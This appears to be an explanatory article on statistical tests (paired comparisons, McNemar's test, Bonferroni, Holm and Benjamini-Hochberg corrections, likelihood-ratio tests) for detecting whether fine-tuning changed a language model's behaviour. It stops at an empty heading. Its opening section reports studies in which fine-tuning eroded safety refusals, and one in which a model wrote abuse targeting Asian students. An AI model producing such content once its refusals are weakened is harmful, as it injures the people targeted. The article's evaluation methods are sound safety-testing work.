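# Statistical tests for whether fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour beyond chance

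## What does it mean to ask whether fine-tuning changed a model beyond chance?

A statistical test for behavioural change compares a language model before and after fine-tuning. It estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Developers and auditors need such tests because training often changes more than its designers intended, and because a model's behavioural scores vary even when the model hasn't changed.

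Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. A developer supplies a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make similar responses more likely. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model safer, for instance by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. A checkpoint is one fixed set of weights, and the usual comparison is between the checkpoints before and after a training step.

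Later fine-tuning can undo safety training, sometimes by accident. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, review experiments in which chat models refused every unsafe instruction before fine-tuning on adversarial examples and about 1% afterwards. They also review cases where ordinary, harmless question-and-answer data weakened a model's refusals, and one where training a model to write insecure code led to unsafe answers on unrelated subjects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses "behavioral coupling" to mean cases where fine-tuning a model towards one behaviour also brings out another. A developer who wants to know what a fine-tune did therefore has to check several behaviours.

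### From a prompt to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and less likely tokens turn up more often.

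In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024), a model $M$ produces a response $M(x)$ to a prompt $x$ with some randomness, and a scoring function $B$ turns the prompt and the response into a number between 0 and 1. The average of that number over a set of prompts is a behavioural measure.

SORRY-Bench, the benchmark that Fraser and colleagues used, is a typical case. It contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 kinds of risk. A second language model, the judge, marks each response as fulfilling the instruction or not, and the harmfulness score is the share of responses that fulfil it.

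### Why an unchanged model gets different scores

The response is partly random, so the score is too. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that one output from before a change and one from after it are single draws from two distributions, so they may differ even when the distributions are identical. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, the same fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one run for requesting abuse aimed at Asian students and wrote the abuse in another.

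How often a model's response changes between runs depends on the prompt. Larsen (2025), in the single-author preprint *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draws). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different labels ("refuse", "partial" or "comply") under different combinations. A prompt counts even if only one of its 20 responses gets a different label, so the overall refusal rate varies much less than these figures might suggest.

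Average scores vary less between runs than individual answers do, because changes in individual answers partly cancel out. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times on each benchmark and changed only the seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one percentage point. The exceptions tended to be small benchmarks. On one with 100 questions, the standard deviation across runs averaged 3.1 points.

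Results vary with the choice of prompts as well as with response sampling, and the variation from prompts remains when every response is deterministic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. With a different 100 questions of the same kind, either count could easily have changed by 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that one model is better.

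Scores also vary with the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance of a safety score to differences among three judge models.

The hardware and software that run a model can change its output even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then diverges. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). On one mathematics benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups was about 9 percentage points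 for one reasoning model and under 2 for an ordinary chat model. An outside user cannot fully control this variation, because the computation may depend on which other requests share the batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Finally, training itself has a random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data with the same settings. After four passes through the data, its harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

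### The vocabulary of testing, with an invented example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives the same 400 harmful prompts to a model's checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning, takes one response per prompt from each, and scores a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0. The earlier checkpoint refuses 340 prompts (85%) and the later one refuses 320 (80%). Both refuse 300, only the earlier one refuses 40, only the later one refuses 20, and neither refuses the remaining 40.

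The paired difference for a prompt is its score after training minus its score before. Here it is −1 for 40 prompts, +1 for 20 and 0 for 340. The average is −20/400 = −0.05, a drop of 5 percentage points.

The null hypothesis is the claim that nothing changed: over all prompts of this kind, the true average difference $d$ is zero. To judge whether −0.05 is surprising under that claim, the evaluator needs the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value if someone repeated the study with fresh prompts and fresh responses. It equals the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts:

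$$\text{variance} = \frac{60}{400} - 0.05^2 = 0.1475, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1475}{400}} \approx 0.0192$$

The observed drop is 0.05/0.0192 ≈ 2.6 standard errors from zero. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, is about 0.009 by the normal approximation. This probability is the p-value, which is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

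Before looking at the data, the evaluator chooses a significance level, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. In this case the evaluator rejects it. If nothing has changed, a rejection is a false positive, and a valid test at level 0.05 produces one in at most 5% of such comparisons. Richter and colleagues checked this by applying their own test to unchanged models, with different seeds for the two sets of responses, and got false positives in fewer than 5% of cases.

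A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from a drop of 8.8 points to a drop of 1.2. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference.

Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size. With 400 prompts and a standard error of 1.9 points, a test at the 0.05 level has about 74% power to detect a true drop of 5 points. Its power falls to about 18% for a true drop of 2 points, so an evaluator would usually miss a drop that small.

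Matching the prompts matters in this example. If the evaluator had treated the two refusal rates as coming from unrelated sets of prompts, the standard error would have been 2.7 points and the p-value about 0.06, too high to reject the null hypothesis. Wang recommends paired comparison because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so taking differences question by question removes much of the shared variation.

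### Four meanings of "did it change?"

The example defined $d$ over all prompts of a certain kind, and that was a choice. The everyday question "did fine-tuning change the model?" can mean any of the following:

1. Do these two checkpoints differ on these prompts?
2. Do they differ on all prompts of this kind?
3. Does the training procedure produce a difference each time someone runs it?
4. Does the content of the training data cause the difference, or does fine-tuning as such?

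*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions actually in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

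The arithmetic behind this is a split of the variance, which Wang writes as total variance = data variance + prediction variance. Data variance comes from prompts that differ in how often they draw a refusal, and prediction variance from different responses to the same prompt. Suppose, in another invented case, that a checkpoint refuses half of the prompts with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. The average refusal rate is 0.7. The data variance is 0.2² = 0.04, the prediction variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17, and the total is 0.21. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the refusal rate in percentage points is:

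| Responses per prompt | For these 400 prompts | For all prompts of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.0 |

Sampling more responses per prompt gives a more precise estimate of what the checkpoint does on these prompts. It reduces uncertainty about other prompts only up to a point, after which only adding prompts helps. The column with the smaller standard errors is correct for a fixed list of questions that matter in themselves, but its values are too small for most safety evaluations, which use their prompts as a sample of what users might ask.

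Neither column covers the training procedure. A test on two checkpoints covers only one training run, however many prompts it uses, so a developer who intends to repeat the recipe needs replicate runs with different seeds. Attributing a change to the content of the data also requires a control fine-tune with the same size and settings but without the content under study. Fraser and colleagues ran something close to such a control by fine-tuning a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Harmfulness rose far less than with the human-written answers, which suggests that the content or format of the data caused most of the increase.

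### The joint null hypothesis

So far there has been one measure. Suppose the evaluator also tracks how often the model agrees with a user's false statement and how often it gives unqualified medical advice, and perhaps a dozen other behaviours. Let $K$ be the number of measures and $d_k$ the true difference in measure $k$, defined according to whichever of the four questions the evaluator has chosen. The joint null hypothesis is

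$$d_1 = d_2 = \dots = d_K = 0$$

The hypothesis is that the true difference is zero for every measure in the set. The observed differences will almost never all be zero, even when the hypothesis is true.

Testing $K$ separate null hypotheses answers $K$ questions, such as "did refusals change?" and "did agreement with false statements change?", one at a time. The joint null hypothesis is a single claim about the whole set, with a single p-value. *Too Many, Too Improbable* (2021) defines it as the intersection of the individual hypotheses, so it is true only if all of them are true. When it is true, a valid test at level 0.05 rejects it at most 5% of the time. Which version is appropriate depends on the claim being made. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) gives the example of a researcher who treats attitudes to abortion, environmentalism and the death penalty as interchangeable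 signs of political orientation, and whose hypothesis is about that orientation. A developer who claims that a fine-tune left safety behaviour unchanged is in a similar position, because a change in any measure would count against the claim.

Rejecting the joint null hypothesis means only that at least one measure changed. If fine-tuning altered only the refusal rate, the joint null hypothesis is false for every set of measures that includes the refusal rate. Rejecting it does not show which measures changed, or whether the change was large or for the worse. With three measures, there are seven combinations that could have changed, and with 20 there are more than a million. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) makes the same point about algorithms compared on several datasets, where rejecting the global null hypothesis is no evidence that the results are consistent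 across datasets.

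## What goes wrong when each measure is tested separately?

The simplest way to check several behaviours is to run one test per measure. Without adjustment, the chance of reporting a change that did not happen grows with the number of measures. Stricter thresholds limit this risk, but they make small real changes easier to miss. Both problems arise even with the best available test for each measure.

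### McNemar's test

When a measure has two outcomes, such as refusing or not refusing, the usual paired test is McNemar's test. It uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. In an invented example, an evaluator gives two checkpoints the same 200 prompts, each containing a false statement, and counts a failure whenever the model agrees with the statement:

| | Fails after training | Passes after training |
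|---|---|---|
| **Fails before training** | 50 | 10 |
| **Passes before training** | 24 | 116 |

The failure rate rises from 60/200 (30%) to 74/200 (37%). Of the 34 prompts that changed, 24 got worse and 10 got better. If training had no effect, each of the 34 would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like the toss of a fair coin. The gap between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √34. Dividing the observed gap by it gives $z$, the distance from zero in standard errors:

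$$z = \frac{24 - 10}{\sqrt{24 + 10}} = \frac{14}{5.83} = 2.40, \qquad p = 0.016$$

An unpaired test of 30% against 37% has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, so $z$ = 7/4.7 = 1.49 and $p$ = 0.14. As in the earlier refusal example, only the paired test rejects the null hypothesis.

The difference comes from the covariance, which measures how far the two scores on a prompt move together:

$$\text{Var}(\text{after} - \text{before}) = \text{Var}(\text{after}) + \text{Var}(\text{before}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\text{after}, \text{before})$$

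The unpaired test leaves out the last term, the covariance. In the example, the two variances add up to 0.443. The checkpoints both fail on the same 25% of prompts, compared with 0.30 × 0.37, or 11.1%, if their scores were unrelated. The covariance is the difference, 0.139. Subtracting it twice from 0.443 leaves 0.165, which reduces the standard error from 4.7 percentage points to 2.9.

Unpaired tests are especially weak on small benchmarks. Wang gives a standard error of 4 points for a model that solves half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. In an unpaired test, the scores of two such models would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant.

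*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses mathematics from experiment design that predates language models to set out paired and unpaired standard errors for model evaluations. It recommends that developers publish pairwise differences with their standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits Miller with explaining why the paired comparison has more power.

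If few prompts change, the normal approximation behind $z$ becomes unreliable. An exact version of McNemar's test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives $p$ = 0.024 in the example. This test is conservative: because counts can only be whole numbers, its false-positive rate is below the stated 5%. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives $p$ = 0.017. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared the two versions in simulations with 20 to 100 items. When there was no real difference, the exact test gave false positives in 1.0% of cases and the mid-p version in 1.9%. When there was a real difference, the exact test detected it in 28% of cases and the mid-p version in 33%.

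Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, applied the paired calculation to fine-tuning. They trained seven models on reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects and tested them in six other languages, with the same 100 questions per language before and after. For each model and language they counted the answers that got worse ($b$) and better ($c$) and computed a 95% interval from

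$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(c - b)^2}{n}}$$

The paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones, depending on the model. The formula fails when no results change. One model got exactly the same Hebrew questions right before and after fine-tuning, so its interval runs from 0 to 0, which is far too narrow for a claim about other questions. The paper presents its 42 intervals as descriptions rather than significance tests, which is a sensible precaution with so many.

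### How false positives accumulate

If nothing has changed, a test at the 0.05 level avoids a false positive 95% of the time. With $K$ independent tests, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^K$, which is about 40% for 10 measures and 64% for 20. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests.

Behavioural measures are rarely independent. Fine-tuning may make answers longer, for example, which could affect several scores at once. Positive correlation between the tests lowers the family-wise error rate. For ten tests with normally distributed statistics and the same correlation between every pair, it is:

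| Correlation between tests | Probability of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 5% |

The expected number of false positives is 0.5 in every row. When the measures are correlated, false positives tend to occur together, so most comparisons have none and a few have several. Finding changes in four of ten highly correlated measures is therefore weaker evidence than four independent findings.

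Not every set of tests needs a correction. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained models to state how confident they were in their answers. They tested three changes separately for GPT-4.1-mini. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank ($p$ = 0.001), confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better ($p$ = 0.001), and accuracy did not change significantly ($p$ = 0.14). These are distinct questions, and multiplying each p-value by three would not change the conclusions. Correction matters for a claim about the whole set, such as "this fine-tune altered the model's safety behaviour".

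### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose that tests of five measures give the invented p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Each correction compares them with its own thresholds:

| Measure | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Agreeing with false statements | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
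| Giving unqualified medical advice | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Using insults | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Disclosing private data | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Hypotheses rejected** | | **1** | **2** | **3** |

Without correction, the evaluator would reject four.

The Bonferroni procedure divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/5 = 0.01, and applies that threshold to every p-value. Only the p-value of 0.004 passes. The family-wise error rate is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, however the tests are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

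Holm's procedure tests the p-values from smallest to largest, comparing each with 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses not yet rejected. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.004 is below 0.05/5 and 0.011 is below 0.05/4, but 0.020 is above 0.05/3, so the procedure stops with two rejections.

Holm's looser thresholds keep the same guarantee. Suppose three of the five null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, it has rejected at most the two false ones, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the three true hypotheses to have a p-value that small, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm rejects everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so Bonferroni has little advantage beyond its simplicity.

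The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets each one's threshold at 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It then rejects the hypothesis with the largest p-value at or below its threshold, along with every hypothesis ranked before it, even if some of those missed their own thresholds. Here the largest p-value to pass is 0.020, with a threshold of 0.030. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation. The procedure suits an evaluator who is screening many measures for follow-up and can tolerate a few false leads.

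The choice of correction can decide whether a published result is significant. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) fine-tuned two models to answer a survey question more like particular groups of people. They ran four main tests of the effects, with uncorrected p-values of 0.0006, 0.0235, about 0.08 and about 0.22. The p-value of 0.0235 was for Qwen3-4B, whose answers moved further from those of the groups it was supposed to match. They used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplied this p-value by four to give a non-significant 0.094. The result would also be non-significant under Holm, where the threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 0.0167, but significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, where it is 0.025.

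A result in the Arabic study also loses significance at the 0.05 level after correction. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy in Amharic rose from 75% to 81%, with six answers improving and none getting worse, and Haj Ahmed and colleagues single this out as a clear gain among their strong models. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives $p$ = 0.016. Multiplying this by six, to correct for testing six languages, gives 0.09.

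### A threshold based on the largest statistic

Bonferroni and Holm guard against the worst possible correlation between tests. If the measures are in fact strongly correlated, their thresholds are stricter than necessary. The Westfall-Young procedure estimates the right threshold from the data. For paired scores, it works as follows:

1. Compute a test statistic, such as $z$, for every measure.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, swap the scores from before and after training, for all measures at once.
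3. Recompute every statistic and record only the largest, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat thousands of times and find the value that the largest statistic exceeds in 5% of the repetitions.
5. Reject the null hypothesis for each measure whose original statistic exceeds that value.

If training changed nothing, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so datasets with those labels swapped show the differences that chance alone produces. Swapping the labels for all the measures together preserves the correlations between them. A step-down version removes the measures already found significant and repeats the calculation for the rest, much as Holm's method does.

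With ten independent measures, the threshold for $z$ is about 2.8, almost the same as Bonferroni's. If every pair of measures has a correlation of 0.8, the threshold falls to about 2.5, and the largest p-value that counts as significant rises from 0.005 to about 0.012. If all ten measures were identical, the threshold would be 1.96, the same as for a single test.

The practical gain from this is less clear. Arawjo's preprint accompanies evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations, and reports simulations of eleven strategies, including no correction. Each simulated study compared 3, 5, 10 or 20 conditions, such as different models, on the same items, and tested every pair. The table gives averages over synthetic datasets with 15 to 1,000 items. Power here means the share of simulations in which the best condition differed significantly from every other, a demanding standard.

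| Correction | False positives, two-outcome scores | Power | False positives, continuous scores | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Friedman-Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 36.4% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

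Romano-Wolf is a step-down method that also uses the largest statistic. Its false-positive rate and Westfall-Young's are closer to the permitted 5% than Holm's, as expected when tests are correlated. The gap widens with more comparisons, and with 20 conditions and continuous scores, Holm's rate falls to 2.3% while Westfall-Young's stays at 4.8%. Yet the gain in power over Holm is only about one percentage point. Benjamini-Hochberg has the most power because its guarantee is weaker. Its low false-positive rate in the table applies when no conditions differ, and it permits more errors when some do.

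Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer, but the advice to use Shaffer's does not carry over to a set of behavioural measures. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logical links between pairwise comparisons. For example, if model A equals model B and B equals C, then A must equal C. Measures such as refusals and medical advice have no such link, so the procedure reduces to Holm's.

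The preprint also advises against Romano-Wolf when any condition has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome, because false positives can then exceed the stated rate. This easily happens in safety evaluations. For example, a checkpoint that refuses 198 of 200 harmful requests has only two observations of the rarer outcome, so Holm is safer there.

### Choosing measures after seeing the scores

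A correction works only if it counts every measure the evaluator examined. Suppose someone looks at 20 independent measures, notices that one has $p$ = 0.01, and reports only that one. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the probability that at least one of the 20 p-values is 0.01 or lower is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%. The correction must also account for less formal choices, such as dropping a measure because it "didn't work" or splitting prompts into topics until one shows a difference.

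An evaluator can avoid this by naming the measures before scoring anything, or by using one half of the prompts to choose the measures and the other half to test them. Drawing new responses to the same prompts is a weaker remedy, since a measure may have stood out because of the particular prompts in the set.

A related error occurs when a developer picks the items with the worst baseline scores, trains the model to improve on them, and retests it on the same items. A very bad score usually reflects both a real weakness and bad luck, and the bad luck does not repeat. The scores therefore tend to improve even without training, which is called regression to the mean.

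In an invented case, a model fails on 30% of prompts in each of 100 topics, and an evaluator draws 20 responses per topic. The five worst topics will show an average failure rate of about 51% by chance alone. On a second run of the same checkpoint, their expected average is 30%. If the topics also differ in reality, the expected score on the second run is

$$\text{expected second score} = \mu + r\,(x - \mu)$$

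where $x$ is the first score, $\mu$ the average over all topics, and $r$ the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences. With $r$ = 0.75, a topic 20 points above the average would fall by 5 points on its own.

Czolgowski and Iyasele had each model play 63 "personas", defined by country, sex, age and education, and rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. They drew 100 answers per persona and measured the distance between the model's answers and those of matching survey respondents, from 0 (identical) to 1. For each model, they then took the five personas with the largest distances, fine-tuned the model on matching respondents' answers to other survey questions, and drew 100 new answers. For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the distance fell for all five, by 0.058 on average (corrected $p$ = 0.002).

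The paper ranks personas by the lower end of a confidence interval, so that a small group of respondents would not qualify through one extreme estimate. But the interval covers only the sampling of human respondents and treats the model's 100 answers as fixed. The same baseline scores also appear to serve as the "before" values, and the paper describes no second run of the untuned model. Noise in the model's answers causes regression to the mean here, but noise in the human data does not, because the same respondents provide the comparison before and after fine-tuning.

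Regression to the mean probably had only a small effect. For the worst persona, 90% of Bielik's answers were the number 5. If its answers had a standard deviation of one scale point, the average of 100 would have a standard error of 0.1 points, or about 0.011 on the 0-to-1 distance. Even a baseline inflated by two standard errors would explain only 0.022 of the 0.058. Regression to the mean cannot explain the result for Qwen3-4B, since four of its five worst personas got worse. A second set of 100 answers from each untuned model would have settled the question with little extra work.

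### Small changes that no separate test detects

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. In the first section's example, a paired test on 400 prompts had about 74% power to detect a true 5-point drop in refusals. If refusals are one of 20 measures and the evaluator applies a Bonferroni correction, the test's significance threshold becomes 0.0025 and its power falls to about 34%.

Separate tests can also miss a real change when no correction for multiple testing is applied. Suppose a fine-tune makes a model slightly worse in five ways, and the evaluator measures each with its own 200 prompts. On every measure, 20 prompts get worse and 11 get better. McNemar's test gives $z$ = 9/√31 = 1.62 and $p$ = 0.11 each time, so none of the five results is significant. Pooling the five measures gives 100 prompts that got worse and 55 that got better, and the same test then gives $z$ = 45/√155 = 3.61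 and $p$ = 0.0003.

DeepSeek-V3.1 shows a similar pattern in the data from Haj Ahmed and colleagues. The intervals for five of its six languages include zero, but the interval for its average gain of 2.3 points runs from 0.8 to 3.8. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 600 answers to translations of the same questions as independent.

Combining results works well when the changes go in the same direction, but opposite changes cancel out. When Czolgowski and Iyasele tested the 58 personas that Bielik was not trained on, the average distance rose by 0.019, which was not significant. But the distance had grown for 20 of the 23 Chinese personas and shrunk for 20 of the 23 Slovak ones.

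## How can nested models test several measures together?

Pooling counts assumes that all the measures move in the same direction. With nested models, an evaluator can state that assumption explicitly and check it. The evaluator writes two statistical models of the scores, which are formulas for how often each outcome occurs, not language models. Training changed nothing in the first model and changed something in the second, larger one. The evaluator then tests whether the larger model fits better by more than chance would explain.

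### Three models of the same counts

In an invented example, an evaluator tracks three kinds of unwanted response and gives each of two checkpoints 200 prompts per measure. No prompt appears twice, so the 1,200 responses are independent. If both checkpoints received the same prompts, the nested models would need to account for the pairing.

| Unwanted response | Before | After | Shift in log-odds | Separate p-value |
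|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 40 (20%) | 54 (27%) | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Agreeing with false statements | 60 (30%) | 75 (37.5%) | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Giving unqualified medical advice | 20 (10%) | 29 (14.5%) | 0.42 | 0.17 |

All three rates rise, but no separate test is significant, even without a correction.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a rate of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and keeps the probability between 0 and 1. For example, adding 0.37 raises a rate of 10% to about 14% and a rate of 50% to about 59%. Models that work on this scale are called logistic models.

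Let $p_{kc}$ be the probability of an unwanted response on measure $k$ at checkpoint $c$, where $c$ is 0 before training and 1 after it. The three models are:

$$\text{No change:}\quad \log\frac{p_{kc}}{1-p_{kc}} = \alpha_k$$

$$\text{Common shift:}\quad \log\frac{p_{kc}}{1-p_{kc}} = \alpha_k + \beta c$$

$$\text{Separate shifts:}\quad \log\frac{p_{kc}}{1-p_{kc}} = \alpha_k + \beta_k c$$

Each measure has its own baseline $\alpha_k$, because some unwanted responses are more common than others. The no-change model's only parameters are these three baselines. The common-shift model adds one parameter, $\beta$, which shifts all the measures equally. The separate-shifts model has six parameters, a baseline and a shift for each measure.

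The models are nested because restricting a larger one produces a smaller one. Setting $\beta$ to zero turns the common-shift model into the no-change model, and making the three $\beta_k$ equal turns the separate-shifts model into the common-shift model. In any nested pair, the smaller model is called the reduced model and the larger is called the full model. The joint null hypothesis corresponds to the no-change model.

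### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability of the observed data if those values are true. With 40 unwanted responses out of 200, a true rate of 20% has about four times the likelihood of a true rate of 25%. The likelihood of a 20% rate is not the probability that the rate is 20%. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, explain that the likelihoods of different parameter values need not add up to one, unlike the probabilities of different outcomes.

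Fitting a model means finding the parameter values with the highest likelihood. Software uses the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product over all responses into a sum. In the example, the highest log-likelihoods are −622.595 for no change, −619.053 for a common shift and −619.022 for separate shifts.

A full model never fits worse than its reduced model, because it can always copy the reduced model's parameter values. The test therefore asks whether the improvement is larger than useless extra parameters would usually bring. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures the improvement:

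$$2\,(L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{reduced}})$$

where each $L$ is the highest log-likelihood of that model. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that, if the reduced model is true and certain conditions hold, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom describes the sum of the squares of $m$ independent standard normal variables. Here $m$ is the number of parameters in the full model minus the number in the reduced one.

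De Lima (2025) sketches why in *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus*. With enough data, both models' best-fitting parameter values are close to the true ones, and the log-likelihood is almost quadratic near its peak. The gap between the two peaks then becomes a sum of independent squares, one for each parameter that the reduced model fixes. A useless parameter therefore adds about 1 to the statistic on average, and the threshold for significance at the 0.05 level rises with the number of parameters, from 3.84 for one degree of freedom to 5.99 for two and 7.81 for three.

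Comparing the three models in pairs gives:

| Full model | Reduced model | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shifts | No change | 7.15 | 3 | 0.067 |
| Common shift | No change | 7.08 | 1 | 0.008 |
| Separate shifts | Common shift | 0.06 | 2 | 0.97 |

Comparing the separate-shifts model with the no-change model tests the joint null hypothesis without assuming the direction of any change. Because the responses are independent, the test statistic is the sum, apart from rounding, of the statistics from testing each measure alone (2.73, 2.52 and 1.89). This test narrowly misses significance, but the common-shift test clearly rejects the same null hypothesis. Comparing the separate-shifts model with the common-shift model gives no evidence that the measures moved by different amounts.

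The best estimate of the common shift is 0.37, which multiplies the odds of an unwanted response by 1.45. The 95% confidence interval for that factor is 1.10 to 1.92.

### Why one shift is easier to detect than three

The common-shift model achieves almost all of the improvement in fit (7.08 out of 7.15) with one extra parameter instead of three, which lowers the threshold from 7.81 to 3.84.

Suppose all three true shifts are 0.37. In repeated studies of this size, the common-shift test would reject the null hypothesis about 76% of the time and the separate-shifts test about 60%. The gap grows with the number of measures. If 20 measures carried the same total evidence, the common-shift test would still have 76% power, but the separate-shifts test would have only about 28%.

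This gain depends on the shifts having the same sign. Suppose agreement with false statements had fallen from 75 to 60 instead of rising from 60 to 75, with the other counts as before. The separate-shifts statistic is still 7.15, because it ignores direction. The common-shift statistic drops to 0.31 ($p$ = 0.58), because the fall cancels most of the rises in the other two measures. Comparing separate shifts with a common shift gives 6.83 on 2 degrees of freedom ($p$ = 0.033), which is evidence that the measures moved differently. A non-significant common-shift test is therefore weak evidence of stability unless the evaluator also makes this comparison.

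Shifts can also be equal in log-odds but unequal in percentage points. In the original example, the three log-odds shifts are nearly the same, but the rates rise by 7, 7.5 and 4.5 percentage points.

### Choosing the models beforehand

An evaluator must choose the restriction before seeing the scores. With three measures, someone who runs both the common-shift and separate-shifts tests at the 0.05 level and reports whichever is significant gets a false positive about 8% of the time. An evaluator who wants to run both can plan to test each at the 0.025 level. The common-shift result in the example would still be significant at that level.

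Coding the measures needs the same care. A common shift makes sense only if a higher score means the same thing on every measure, such as worse behaviour. For some measures the right direction is debatable, since longer answers, for example, could be more helpful or more evasive. If the evaluator codes the measures after seeing the results so that every shift is positive, the false-positive rate with three equally precise measures is about 17%.

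In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) used models planned in advance to test whether methods that combine several calls to a language model, such as a debate between copies of it, solve more problems than a single call. Their smallest logistic model predicts whether an answer is correct from the problem's difficulty and the language model used. A larger one adds the method, and a third lets the method's effect vary with difficulty. They found no sign that the benefit of the multi-call methods grows with difficulty. A further logistic model let each method's effect depend on the language model, and it showed strong differences between language models on all three benchmarks. They label that analysis exploratory, so its finding needs confirmation on new data.

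### F, Wald and score tests

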